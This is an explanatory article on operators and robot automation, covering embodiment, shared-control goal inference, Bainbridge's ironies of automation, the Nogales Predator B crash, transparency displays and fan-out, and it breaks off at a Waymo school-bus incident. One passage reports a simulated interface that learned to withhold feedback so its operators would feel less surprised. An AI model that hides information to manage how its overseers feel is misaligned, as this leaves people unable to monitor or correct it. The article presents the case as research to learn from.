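In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the rubber hand begins to feel like the person's own. Researchers hope operators will feel something similar with robots, which they call embodiment. It has three parts: the operator feels that the robot is part of them, that they are where the robot is, and that they control its movements.

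Hejrati, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Manipulators with Enhanced Transparency*, argue that strong embodiment is crucial for teleoperation, because operators who experience the machine as an extension of their body need less thought to control it. They connected a large hydraulic arm, of the kind used in construction, to a frame that operators wear on their arm and that passes forces back to them. Ten people scored about 50% higher on embodiment with a virtual-reality headset than with a monitor. The headset made the hydraulic arm feel more like their own, but the score doesn't show whether they controlled it better.

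In *The effects of right temporoparietal junction stimulation on embodiment, presence, and performance* (Cesari, Orrù and colleagues, 2024), 26 people drove a virtual rover along a winding line in two sessions, one of them with weak electrical stimulation of a brain region involved in the sense of one's body. Those who reported more embodiment drove less accurately and more slowly (a standardised coefficient of 0.28). The researchers had expected embodiment to help, and suggest that these participants attended to the virtual hand on the joystick instead of the route.

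That result depends on a statistical model that assumed embodiment to be the cause. Driving poorly may equally have made people more aware of the hand they were struggling with. The stimulation offers a better test because the researchers controlled it. It weakened people's feeling that the virtual body was their own but did not significantly change driving accuracy or lap time. However, it also made people feel more present in the scene, so this test does not isolate the effect of embodiment either. This evidence does not establish that embodiment improves or harms control.

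Embodiment is also difficult to measure. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, notes that expectation and suggestion affect questionnaire answers, and that these answers can conflict with behavioural measures such as where people feel their hidden hand is. In Mariano's second experiment, how strongly people felt that the virtual hand was theirs did not reliably predict either measure of agency.

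Embodiment might also hide the robot's contribution. Its advocates value it partly because operators who feel embodied in a robot are less disturbed by differences between its movements and their own. But when software blends its commands with the operator's, those differences are the only sign of what the software did. An operator who no longer minds small differences may stop noticing them, and then believe the arm is following their hand when the software has steered it aside.

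Force feedback may instead make the software's adjustments easier to notice, because an operator who feels every force on the arm can predict closely how it should move. The prosthesis experiment fits this view, since people using the cable noticed the reflex at every delay. How a system creates embodiment may therefore matter more than how strong the embodiment is. A convincing picture can hide a deviation that a direct physical link would reveal. An experimenter could test this by changing α without warning while people work with a headset or a monitor, with and without force feedback, and counting how often they notice.

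A simulation by Falcone shows how an interface could go wrong if it were designed only to feel right. The software adjusted a device to surprise its simulated operators as little as possible, using pupil size as a sign of surprise. It ended up withholding feedback, because a signal that never arrives can't contradict what the operator expects. A version that also aimed for task success and had a minimum level of feedback avoided this. Both versions were tested only on simulated people.

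### When the software has the wrong goal

Early systems inferred the operator's goal from the controls or from where the operator was looking. Newer ones also use camera images and tracked hand and head movements, according to *I See What You Want* (2026). The basic difficulty remains that the same action can serve different goals. A person may pick up a cup to drink from it or to clear the table. The software in *I See What You Want* therefore predicts the current action and the purpose behind it separately, so that researchers can see which it got wrong.

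Software also can't infer a goal that isn't on its list. The probabilities cover only the listed objects and always add up to 100%, so if the operator reaches for an unlisted eraser, the software interprets the movement as a reach for the nearest listed object. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) treats incomplete or inaccurate lists as the more realistic case. In its experiment with 18 users, one form of assistance used such lists and another used a camera on the arm to find possible targets.

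A change of mind causes trouble even when the list is complete. Suppose the software gives the pen a 90% probability, but the operator now wants the stapler. If each new push is three times as likely from someone who wants the stapler as from someone who wants the pen, the pen's probability drops to 75% after the first push, 50% after the second and 25% after the third. The arm resists the operator's clear instruction until the third push, when the stapler becomes the more likely target.

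Operators naturally respond by pushing harder, which may not help. The part of Chen's calculation that reacts fastest compares only the direction of the operator's command with the direction of each possible movement. Steering more directly at the stapler therefore gives the software better evidence, but pushing harder in the same direction does not. An operator who doesn't know this can't learn it from the arm's movement. Designers must also choose how many recent pushes the software relies on. Using only the latest push makes it react quickly but follow every tremor of the hand, while using several makes it steadier but slower to accept a new goal.

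*Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) reports a case in which a user was moving a real robot arm towards a pill bottle when the system mispredicted the goal and gave help that worked against the user's commands. Users still rated their sense of control higher than with a competing form of assistance, and felt faster than without any help. A system can therefore get good average ratings even if it sometimes works against its users.

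Chen and colleagues had twelve people do 36 grasps each. In some grasps people kept to one object, in some they switched to another halfway, and in some they went back and forth between two. The study compared no assistance, plain blending of the person's commands with the robot's, and blending that also signalled the robot's intention. Plain blending shortened the task, but it did not bring the person's and the robot's commands noticeably closer together. When people wavered between objects, the commands diverged more than without assistance. A sound told people when to switch, so operators who hesitate for their own reasons may behave differently.

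### Showing the operator what the robot intends

One remedy is to show the inferred goal on a screen. Chen and colleagues object that a separate screen draws the eyes away from the work, that graphics laid over the scene need extra equipment, and that coloured lights and sounds can convey only a few simple states. The first two objections are weaker in teleoperation, where the operator is already looking at a screen or wearing a headset. Software could draw one arrow for the operator's command, another for its own, and an outline around the object it has inferred to be the goal. In the steering example, an arrow 4 degrees to the right and a marked post would show both what the robot is doing and why.

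Another idea is to use the controls themselves. Horiguchi (2005), in *Design of Co-Adaptive Interface System for Supporting Joint Task*, connected a person and a robot that avoids obstacles through one force-feedback joystick, so that the stick carried information in both directions. Chen and colleagues let the arm's own resistance carry the message, which also works with an ordinary joystick. While the software is unsure of the goal, it brakes the arm by an amount that depends on direction:

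d = d1 − d2 × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the operator's direction and the direction that fits the goal the software has inferred, d1 is the basic resistance, and d2 grows with the software's confidence. With d1 = 2, the value in the experiment, and d2 = 1, the resistance is 1 when the operator moves in the direction that fits the goal, 2 at right angles to it, and 3 in the opposite direction. The arm therefore feels sluggish when the operator moves in a direction that doesn't fit the inferred goal. Once confidence passes a threshold, the software stops braking and pulls the arm towards that goal.

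With this method, people finished significantly faster than with plain blending or no assistance, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Nine had a background in robotics, and all had 15 minutes of instruction and practice, so they knew what the resistance meant. An untrained pilot, like the one in the mine whose drone moved less than commanded, might think a sluggish machine was faulty.

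The experiment also can't distinguish whether the arm's pull informed operators of its goal or just pushed their commands towards it. An arm that pulls towards the pen will bring the two sets of commands closer together even if the operator doesn't know why it is pulling. People rated how well they understood the robot's cues, but nobody paused a trial to ask them which object the robot had inferred. If the software is confident about the wrong object, the arm will pull towards that object instead.

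Chen's system also uses resistance to signal that the robot arm is near a posture where it loses the ability to move in some directions. The software brakes or pulls to keep the arm away from these postures. When both signals produce braking, a formula combines them into one force dominated by the stronger, so resistances of 3 and 1 combine to about 3.01. The operator feels only the combined force and has to work out whether the robot has misread the goal or the arm is near one of these postures.

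## Losing track of automation that usually works

An operator who shares control with software still has a hand on the stick and can feel the arm resist. Under supervisory control, the operator lets go of the stick and has to follow a machine that mostly runs without them. Human factors researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they no longer follow the machine closely enough to take over well. Reliable machines can cause this more easily than unreliable ones because they give operators so little to do.

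### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can, but still leave operators the difficult tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These are usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

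Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. Their clumsy corrections make the fault harder to find, because a swing in the readings could come from the fault or from their last action. The fault may also require unusual actions, so the operator may need more skill than usual after losing some of it.

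Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

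Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

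Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never practise manual control. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she argued that training should teach general strategies for diagnosing one. Her five-page argument relies on other people's studies and includes no new experiment, but others later tested parts of it.

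### How understanding runs down

Suppose an underwater robot has to stay beside a pipeline while its camera inspects a weld. At first the operator steers it by hand and can tell from each correction how hard the current is pushing and how quickly the robot responds. Then the operator switches on automatic position hold.

Once the automation holds the robot in place, the operator has nothing to correct and no longer learns from correcting it. The video shows the weld but not the effort needed to keep the robot next to it. The operator checks the thruster readings every minute at first, finds that they are normal each time, and eventually checks every ten minutes. This is reasonable, since after fifty normal readings the next one will probably be normal too, and there is other work to do.

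As the current gets stronger, the software uses 40% of the available thrust, then 70%, then 95%, and the picture stays steady. The operator still thinks the water is as calm as it was an hour ago. When the current exceeds what the thrusters can counter, the robot swings into the pipe. The failure seems sudden to the operator, although it had been developing for an hour.

Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault in this way by working against it until it is too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual trends and to fail obviously. She thought designers should not make machines get worse gradually under strain, as people are often praised for doing, because a gradual failure is hard to notice. For the underwater robot, a warning at 70% thrust would give the operator time to act.

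### A lever with two functions

An operator who is watching closely can also misjudge the machine's state. A mode error is an action that would be right in one state of the machine but is wrong in its current state. A common example is typing a password with the caps lock on. When a machine then does something its operator can't explain, human factors researchers call this an automation surprise. In slides on cockpits with computer screens, Endsley says flight management systems make navigation much more accurate, but lists mode errors, wrong programming and pilots being out of the loop among their potentially catastrophic errors.

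On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, crashed after such an error while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. It came down at night near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the controls in detail in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

The ground station had two almost identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew the aircraft from the first and a Border Patrol agent ran its camera from the second. Both had a "condition lever". On the console flying the aircraft, the lever's forward position kept the fuel valve open and its middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the iris, and its middle position, where it usually stood, locked the setting. If the first console failed, the pilot could move control to the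 second. Under the checklist, the pilot had to match the levers before switching.

*Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the NTSB's accident report hosted on Aviation Accident Summaries, gives the order of events. Shortly after the pilot came back on duty at 3 a.m., the first console froze. He checked that the ignition and the stability system were on at the second console, then switched to it without using the checklist. He later said he had been in a hurry. The table compares what he thought was happening with what the aircraft was doing.

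| Moment | What the pilot saw or believed | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
| The first console freezes | The flight data have stopped updating, so control must move to the second console | Flying with its engine running |
| Control moves to the second console | The ignition and stability system are on | Closing its fuel valve, because the lever is in the middle |
| The aircraft loses height | The cause is unclear, and the second console seems to have frozen too | Gliding on battery power, still able to receive commands |
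| The crew turns off the ground transmitter | The aircraft should climb to 15,000 feet and circle until the link returns | Following the programmed route while sinking out of radio range |

The second console was working. According to the NTSB, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. But the display in front of him left out the engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need them. A lower screen showed engine warnings among many others, in no order of urgency, and the station used the same tone for every kind of fault.

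He also had good reason to suspect a frozen console, because the consoles had frozen nine times in the previous three months, twice on the ground before this flight. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose consoles have no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. His records showed no completed training in handing over control in the air. His instructor, who was supposed to be in the room, came in after the crew had cut the link. The instructor then saw that the controls were in the wrong positions.

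Cutting the link turned a recoverable mistake into a crash, and the aircraft's automation made things worse. To save battery power, it switched off the satellite link, which could have served as a backup, and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers the aircraft's position and altitude. Werfelman (2007) reports in *Reining in the UAs* that a controller told the pilot at about 3:40 that he had lost radar contact. Seconds later the pilot reported a lost data link but didn't mention that the aircraft had been losing altitude, and neither of them declared an emergency.

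The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, with the unresolved freezes, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. It also found that the crew of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had shut off their engine by switching consoles in July 2004 and had managed to restart it. The checklist was therefore a known weak point, and it depended on someone remembering it in the dark with a frozen screen. After the crash, the manufacturer proposed changes that included blocking the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match, which would protect even a hurried pilot.

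*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to Bainbridge's argument, criticises treating variation in what people do as a liability that training, procedures, design and automation should control. It argues that few of these solutions would work if people couldn't adapt. At Nogales the pilot did adapt, but his improvisation brought the aircraft down because he misunderstood the situation. The crash doesn't refute the argument, but people need good information to adapt well.

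The Nogales crash is strong evidence that confusing modes can mislead operators. It tells us little about boredom, because the pilot had been at the controls for less than an hour and the equipment was known to be unreliable. To find out whether people lose track of reliable automation, researchers have to make it fail in the laboratory.

### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored rules. They varied how much of the decision people kept, and then the expert system failed. People who had low situation awareness took longer to decide once they were on their own. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is given a route may only glance at it, without weighing and remembering the facts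 as they would if they had to choose one.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others. They ranked the versions of a system in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when the automation covers later stages of a job or has more authority within a stage. For example, a rescue robot's software might only highlight obstacles, or it might also judge whether a gap is wide enough, choose a route, and drive it. When choosing a route, it might offer the operator three options, take one unless the operator objects, or take one without asking.

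Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was calculated for each experiment. It is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
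| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help until it failed, and then to hurt. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, tau was −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after the failure, but 0 for workload, so participants lost awareness without finding the work any easier. In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues on controlling a simulated robot arm, more automation came with much better routine performance and much lower reported workload, but also with the strongest loss of awareness of all the experiments.

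The results behind the averages vary a lot. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found that it fell, four found no change and two found that it rose. Tau also shows only the direction of a difference, so an experiment with two versions and one significant difference scores 1 or −1 however large the difference is. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low awareness. That brings back part of the old circularity, because some of the link between awareness and error is then true by definition.

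Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which automation becomes risky. The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure was steepest when software went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The second figure is less certain because only two of the six measured performance after a failure. It is still sensible to recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a bad takeover would be serious. Onnasch and colleagues did not find the middle level that Endsley and Kiris had hoped for, at which automation brings benefits without this risk.

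Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such general models help designers at all. They write that the models were of little use in predicting how people performed in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, and most learned an unfamiliar task in a short time. The pattern looked the same in the experiments with professionals, but there were too few of these to show whether experience protects people. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build a prototype and test it in conditions close to the real work. This is safer for any one control room, but it gives designers little guidance before the first prototype exists.

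### Taking back the wheel

Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver who has left most of the driving to the car may need about 15 seconds to take over again, and as many as 40 before the car is fully steady. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 420 metres in 15 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in 40. A warning given when the obstacle is in view comes far too late for a driver who needs that long.

Drivers can therefore have their hands on the wheel without being in control of the car. They can grab the wheel almost at once, but they still have to find out how fast the car is going, who is in the next lane, and why the software stopped driving. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed a quarter of an hour or more to understand their situation, but their plants changed slowly enough to give them that time.

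Many cars now have only partial automation, in which the car steers and keeps its speed while the driver has to keep watching. The evidence on these cars is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the studies because their findings were mixed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road. Results like these may depend on how long people had used the system, because the less frequent checking that Bainbridge's argument predicts should appear only after many uneventful trips.

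### Showing what the machine is doing

One remedy is transparency, for which the scheme that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 sets out three levels. They correspond to Endsley's perception, understanding and projection. The console at Nogales could have used all three:

| Level | What the display shows | Possible message at Nogales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goal and action | This console is flying the aircraft. Fuel valve closed, engine stopped. |
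| 2 | Reasoning | The condition lever is in the cut-off position. |
| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | The aircraft can't hold its height. Radio contact will probably end within minutes. |

Level 1 alone would have ruled out the pilot's theory that the console had frozen, level 2 would have shown him which lever to move, and level 3 would have made clear that cutting the link was a bad idea. The NTSB also found that pilots did not know the path the aircraft would first take after losing contact. One pilot had set the lost-link altitude at take-off and had not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher altitude.

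A display that helps someone find one fault may hinder someone doing four tasks at once. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a simple simulator, they had to keep a moving circle on a target, put out warning lights, follow radio instructions and balance fuel between tanks at the same time. When a computer model predicted too much workload, the software could take over one of the tasks. Only some sessions included a display of the automation's state and its reasons. In some sessions the software suggested a handover and the pilot decided, and in others it took the task without asking.

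The transparent display raised workload and lowered awareness, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Pilots who used it juggled the tasks less efficiently and responded less well to the warning lights. They also did worse on SAGAT questions about what the situation meant (partial eta squared 0.35) and what would happen next (0.62), both large effects on a scale from 0 to 1. The most obvious explanation is that the display gave pilots one more panel to read.

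The pilots' ratings of their workload and awareness hardly changed, and neither did their heart and pupil measurements. "Higher workload" in this experiment therefore mostly means worse performance on the other tasks. Pilots who felt no busier had no reason to switch the display off.

Letting the pilot decide had a clearer benefit. Pilots understood the situation much better when they had agreed to a handover (an effect of 0.63), probably because they knew it was coming. They also spent less time looking at the fuel task once the software had taken it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the pilots' trust was better placed. It could equally be the start of checking less often, which leaves people out of the loop. Which interpretation is right depends on how often the software makes mistakes.

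Critics of transparency also fear that it creates undeserved trust, because a display that shows a reason for every action can make a wrong action look well considered. The experiment provides little evidence of this, since the display did not reliably change trust (p = 0.098). But the experiment was designed to study handovers, and a test of undeserved trust would need software that gives plausible reasons for bad decisions. The same concern applies to AI agents that explain their own work.

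Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the details by default and letting pilots call them up. That suits a pilot with four tasks, but at Nogales the pilot didn't know which details to ask for. A reasonable compromise is to always show the machine's current state, especially its mode, and let the pilot call up its reasoning with one button.

Bainbridge speculated that a very clear display could leave operators poorly prepared when something goes wrong. People remember information better when they have had to think about it. If the display shows the state of a plant so clearly that operators never have to work anything out, they may react quickly for years but learn little about how the plant works. Testing this would take a long study.

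### Automation that frees attention

Software can also improve operators' understanding by taking over work that distracts them. A drone pilot who has to correct for gusts by hand has little attention left for the mine wall. Bainbridge cited evidence for this from a pair of studies. People controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall control in a cockpit simulator with many things going on.

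In another study she cited, pilots reported how far ahead they were planning. When conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, they planned less with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with those conditions. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more with the autopilot on, because it left them free to think. If automation generally draws attention away from the problems it handles and frees attention for others, experimenters should ask what people are aware of, not just whether automation raises or lowers their awareness.

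*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, reports one of the two experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis in which awareness rose with automation (a tau of +0.60). Workload ratings rose too, so participants had no spare attention, and they may have known more because they were working harder. Performance after a failure showed no consistent trend as automation increased (a tau of 0.025).

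Automation frees attention only if it lightens the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation that leaves the workload unchanged, or only makes it more diffuse, can harm the performance of the whole system. Designers therefore have to consider how to divide a task between person and machine, and how control passes between them. Leaving operators a small share of the work might help keep them alert, much as Bainbridge wanted some manual control in each shift to keep them in practice.

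More automation can be worthwhile even if people handle its failures badly, though no time saved makes up for a failure that kills someone. Suppose automation saves two minutes on every job that goes well and adds an hour each time it fails. Over 100 jobs, one failure would mean saving 198 minutes and losing 60, while five failures would mean saving 190 and losing 300. But operators get less practice as failures become rarer, so the next recovery may take two hours instead of one.

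The benefit also depends on how the spare attention is used. A pilot who uses it to think about a failing engine will understand the aircraft better, but an operator whose employer assigns them five more robots will have no spare attention left.

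## Stepping in when one of many robots needs help

One person can look after several robots if each robot mostly runs itself. Some operators watch all the camera feeds at once. Others work by exception, doing something else until a robot sends an alert.

Suppose a delivery robot stops in front of a dug-up pavement. The operator gets an alert and has to find out which robot this is, where it was going, what is in its way and what it has already tried. The operator then decides whether it should wait, take another street or get help from someone nearby. In the last step, the hand-back, the operator gives the instruction, returns control to the robot and, ideally, watches until it is moving again. Unlike someone who stopped paying attention while monitoring a robot, an operator who steps in only when alerted may never have followed this one, and has to work out the situation from scratch at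 every alert.

### How many robots one person can handle

One estimate comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out, and derive it from two quantities. The neglect time, NT, is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. The interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up a share IT / (IT + NT) of the operator's time, and the fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

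robots per operator = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 300 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 300 / 30 + 1 = 11 robots. But the 30 seconds may cover only the time at the controls. If the operator also needs 45 seconds to regain awareness of the robot's situation, each intervention takes 75 seconds, and one person can handle only 300 / 75 + 1 = 5 robots.

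Olsen and Goodrich would count those 45 seconds from the start. They divide an interaction into choosing a robot, taking in its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan through the controls. They think taking in the situation probably limits fan-out most, whatever the robots can do. This step is easy to miss when timing an interaction, because the operator is only looking and thinking.

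The table shows what different improvements would achieve in this example.

| Case | NT | IT | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time at the controls | 300 s | 30 s | 11 |
| With 45 seconds to regain awareness | 300 s | 75 s | 5 |
| Awareness regained in half the time | 300 s | 52.5 s | 6.7 |
| Instructions that take no time at all | 300 s | 45 s | 7.7 |
| Robots that work alone for twice as long | 600 s | 75 s | 9 |

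Making robots more independent may not let an operator handle more of them, because finding out what has happened to a robot may take longer after it has been left alone for ten minutes. If regaining awareness then takes 120 seconds instead of 45, the estimated number of robots one operator can handle is 600 / 150 + 1 = 5, and the extra independence has gained nothing. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that engineers can raise the neglect time just by slowing a robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can look after more robots, but they may get less done.

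The formula uses average times. Five robots that each need 75 seconds of attention in every 375 fill the operator's time completely, so if two stop at the same moment, the second stands still for at least 75 seconds. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* examines such effects mathematically and in simulation. It finds that the largest workable team depends on how much both times vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots, but is always at least as large as the fan-out.

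Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Fan-Out Revisited*. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The results probably differ because of what real operators know. Perkins and colleagues split the neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long the operator believes it can. If the robot in the example can manage 300 seconds but a wary operator returns after 120, the simple formula gives 120 / 75 + 1 = 2.6 robots. If the operator believes it can manage 600, the robot is stuck for the last 300 seconds. Either way, the operator's wrong mental model keeps the team below the capacity the robots would allow, even when nobody makes a visible mistake.

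### Stepping in too early

Operators who watch a robot struggle have to judge whether it will free itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. They saw a 3D map, the robot's camera images and its status, and could step in once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in. Each run contained a planned failure, and the researchers set the reference time for stepping in at ten seconds after the failure.

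The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some background in robotics and the five experienced operators. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing near a wall, while experienced operators gave the robot time to recover. The researchers then continued each simulation from the chosen waypoint. Robots explored significantly more with help from the two more experienced groups than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference.

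Nineteen participants rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and the middle group only 4.2. The novices could not find out if their confidence was misplaced, because the simulation stopped as soon as they placed a waypoint, before they could see where it led. An operator who hands a robot back and turns at once to the next alert does not see the result either.

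In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. An alert for being stuck would not have gone off, because the robot kept moving.

The analysis treats the 108 runs as independent although each person did four, which overstates the certainty of the differences between groups, and only five participants were experienced operators. Participants also had only one robot to watch, so they could easily wait to see whether it recovered. When an operator is watching ten robots, waiting on one uses up time that the other nine may need.

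Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues recommend clear requests for novices and fewer interruptions for experts. With clear requests, novices would not have to judge when to step in, but they would still have to choose a useful waypoint.

### Who decides to switch

A robot with variable autonomy can switch between levels of autonomy, for example from driving itself to following an operator's joystick, and either the robot or the operator can start the switch. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared the two arrangements in a simulated office, where operators steered a robot or monitored it while also doing a second task. The work was more efficient and the workload lower when the robot started the switch, but operators were more aware of the situation when they started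 it themselves.

A person who decides when to take over has to keep following the robot, which would explain both results. The finding also agrees with the experiment on army aviators, who understood the situation better when they had agreed to each handover. But the operators in the study rated their own awareness, and people may feel better informed simply because they made the decision. The gain in efficiency is therefore better established than the loss of awareness.

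When an operator has a single robot, either of them can start a switch of control. With a large fleet, the operator can't follow every robot closely enough to decide when each one needs help, so most switches have to start with the robot. Designers then have to help the operator quickly understand the robot's situation after the alert.

### A summary for someone who has just arrived

Telling the operator what matters in a scene can save time. In *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) turn raw sensor readings into scores for things such as danger to the robot or signs that people have been there. They call this information semantic because it concerns what a scene means. Their framework also combines the scores into a single number that indicates when a scene is complicated enough to need the operator.

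In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), the same team tested showing operators three scores from 0 to 1, for signs of human activity, radiation and interference with the robot's laser scanner. Personal belongings on the ground, for example, raised the human activity score. Participants had five minutes to guide a small wheeled robot through a mock disaster site and look for victims. They could let it follow a planned route or steer it themselves. At the same time, they had to judge whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images. The scores appeared on the screen in one of two runs.

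The researchers recruited 16 people and analysed data from 14. With the scores, participants switched between levels of autonomy sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040), reported a lower workload (p = 0.007) and trusted their own awareness more (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims and did no better on the shapes.

The team tested 12 measures and did not correct for the number of tests, since it regarded the study as exploratory. The strictest common correction would require each p-value to be below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, and none of the three is. The quicker switching may also have little to do with the summary. A warning sound played whenever a score rose, and the researchers had trained participants to consider steering the robot themselves when the situation changed. Participants may have responded to the sound without reading the scores. Some waited for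 the three-second sound to finish before switching.

Operators can also trust their own awareness more without being more aware. An operator who reads "signs of human activity: 0.8" knows that something is there, but still has to look at the picture to find out whether it is a victim's bag or a rescuer's. An experimenter could test whether the summary helps with this by calling people in at an unexpected moment, with and without the scores, and asking what they are looking at.

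### What draws an operator's eye

Operators who watched the robots continuously would not have to start from nothing when one needed help, if they had been looking at the right one. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded where 12 people with no experience as robot operators looked while they watched two robots for eight minutes. Each robot appeared in three recorded videos, shot from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. For each activity, the researchers took the share of gaze switches to a robot that happened during that activity and divided it by the share of time the robot spent on it. If a robot drives 40% of the time but only 20% of the switches to it happen while it drives, driving scores 0.5.

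Precise work with the gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. People naturally watch a hand that is doing something, but a robot that needs help is often standing still. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to have found a new object. The participants weren't responsible for rescuing the robots, so paid operators might look at a stationary robot more often.

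Attune helps identify what draws a particular operator's attention, so that designers can adjust the robots or the screen to that person. After the session, it replays selected moments, from five seconds before the operator's eyes moved until half a second after, and the operator explains why they looked away. A language model then groups the explanations into patterns for the operator to check.

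It is unclear how much these patterns depend on the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about which actions drew attention was 0.24 among all 12 participants but between 0.54 and 0.70 among those who had watched the same kind of scene, so what the robots were doing seems to have mattered a great deal. Participants also had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. Some doubted their own explanations, and one could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or made them "fake remember".

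An operator called in by an alert would not have this last problem, because they have no earlier impression to distort. A replay would show them something new, such as a wheel catching on a kerb just before the robot stopped. Zhou and colleagues did not test alerts, so how much such a replay would help is still a guess. In the fan-out example, a five-second replay that cut the time for regaining awareness from 45 seconds to 25 would shorten each intervention to 60 seconds and raise the number of robots per operator from 5 to 6. A short list of recent attempts beside the video would show what the replay is too short to include, such as the robot trying the same gap three times in the last few minutes.

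### A question about a school bus

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 and involved a driverless taxi from the US company Waymo. Waymo cars can contact a remote assistant when they can't resolve a situation.

A school bus had stopped on the other side of an undivided road with two lanes in each direction, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which requires drivers to stop. It was 7:55 a.m., and Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports clear weather and a dry road.

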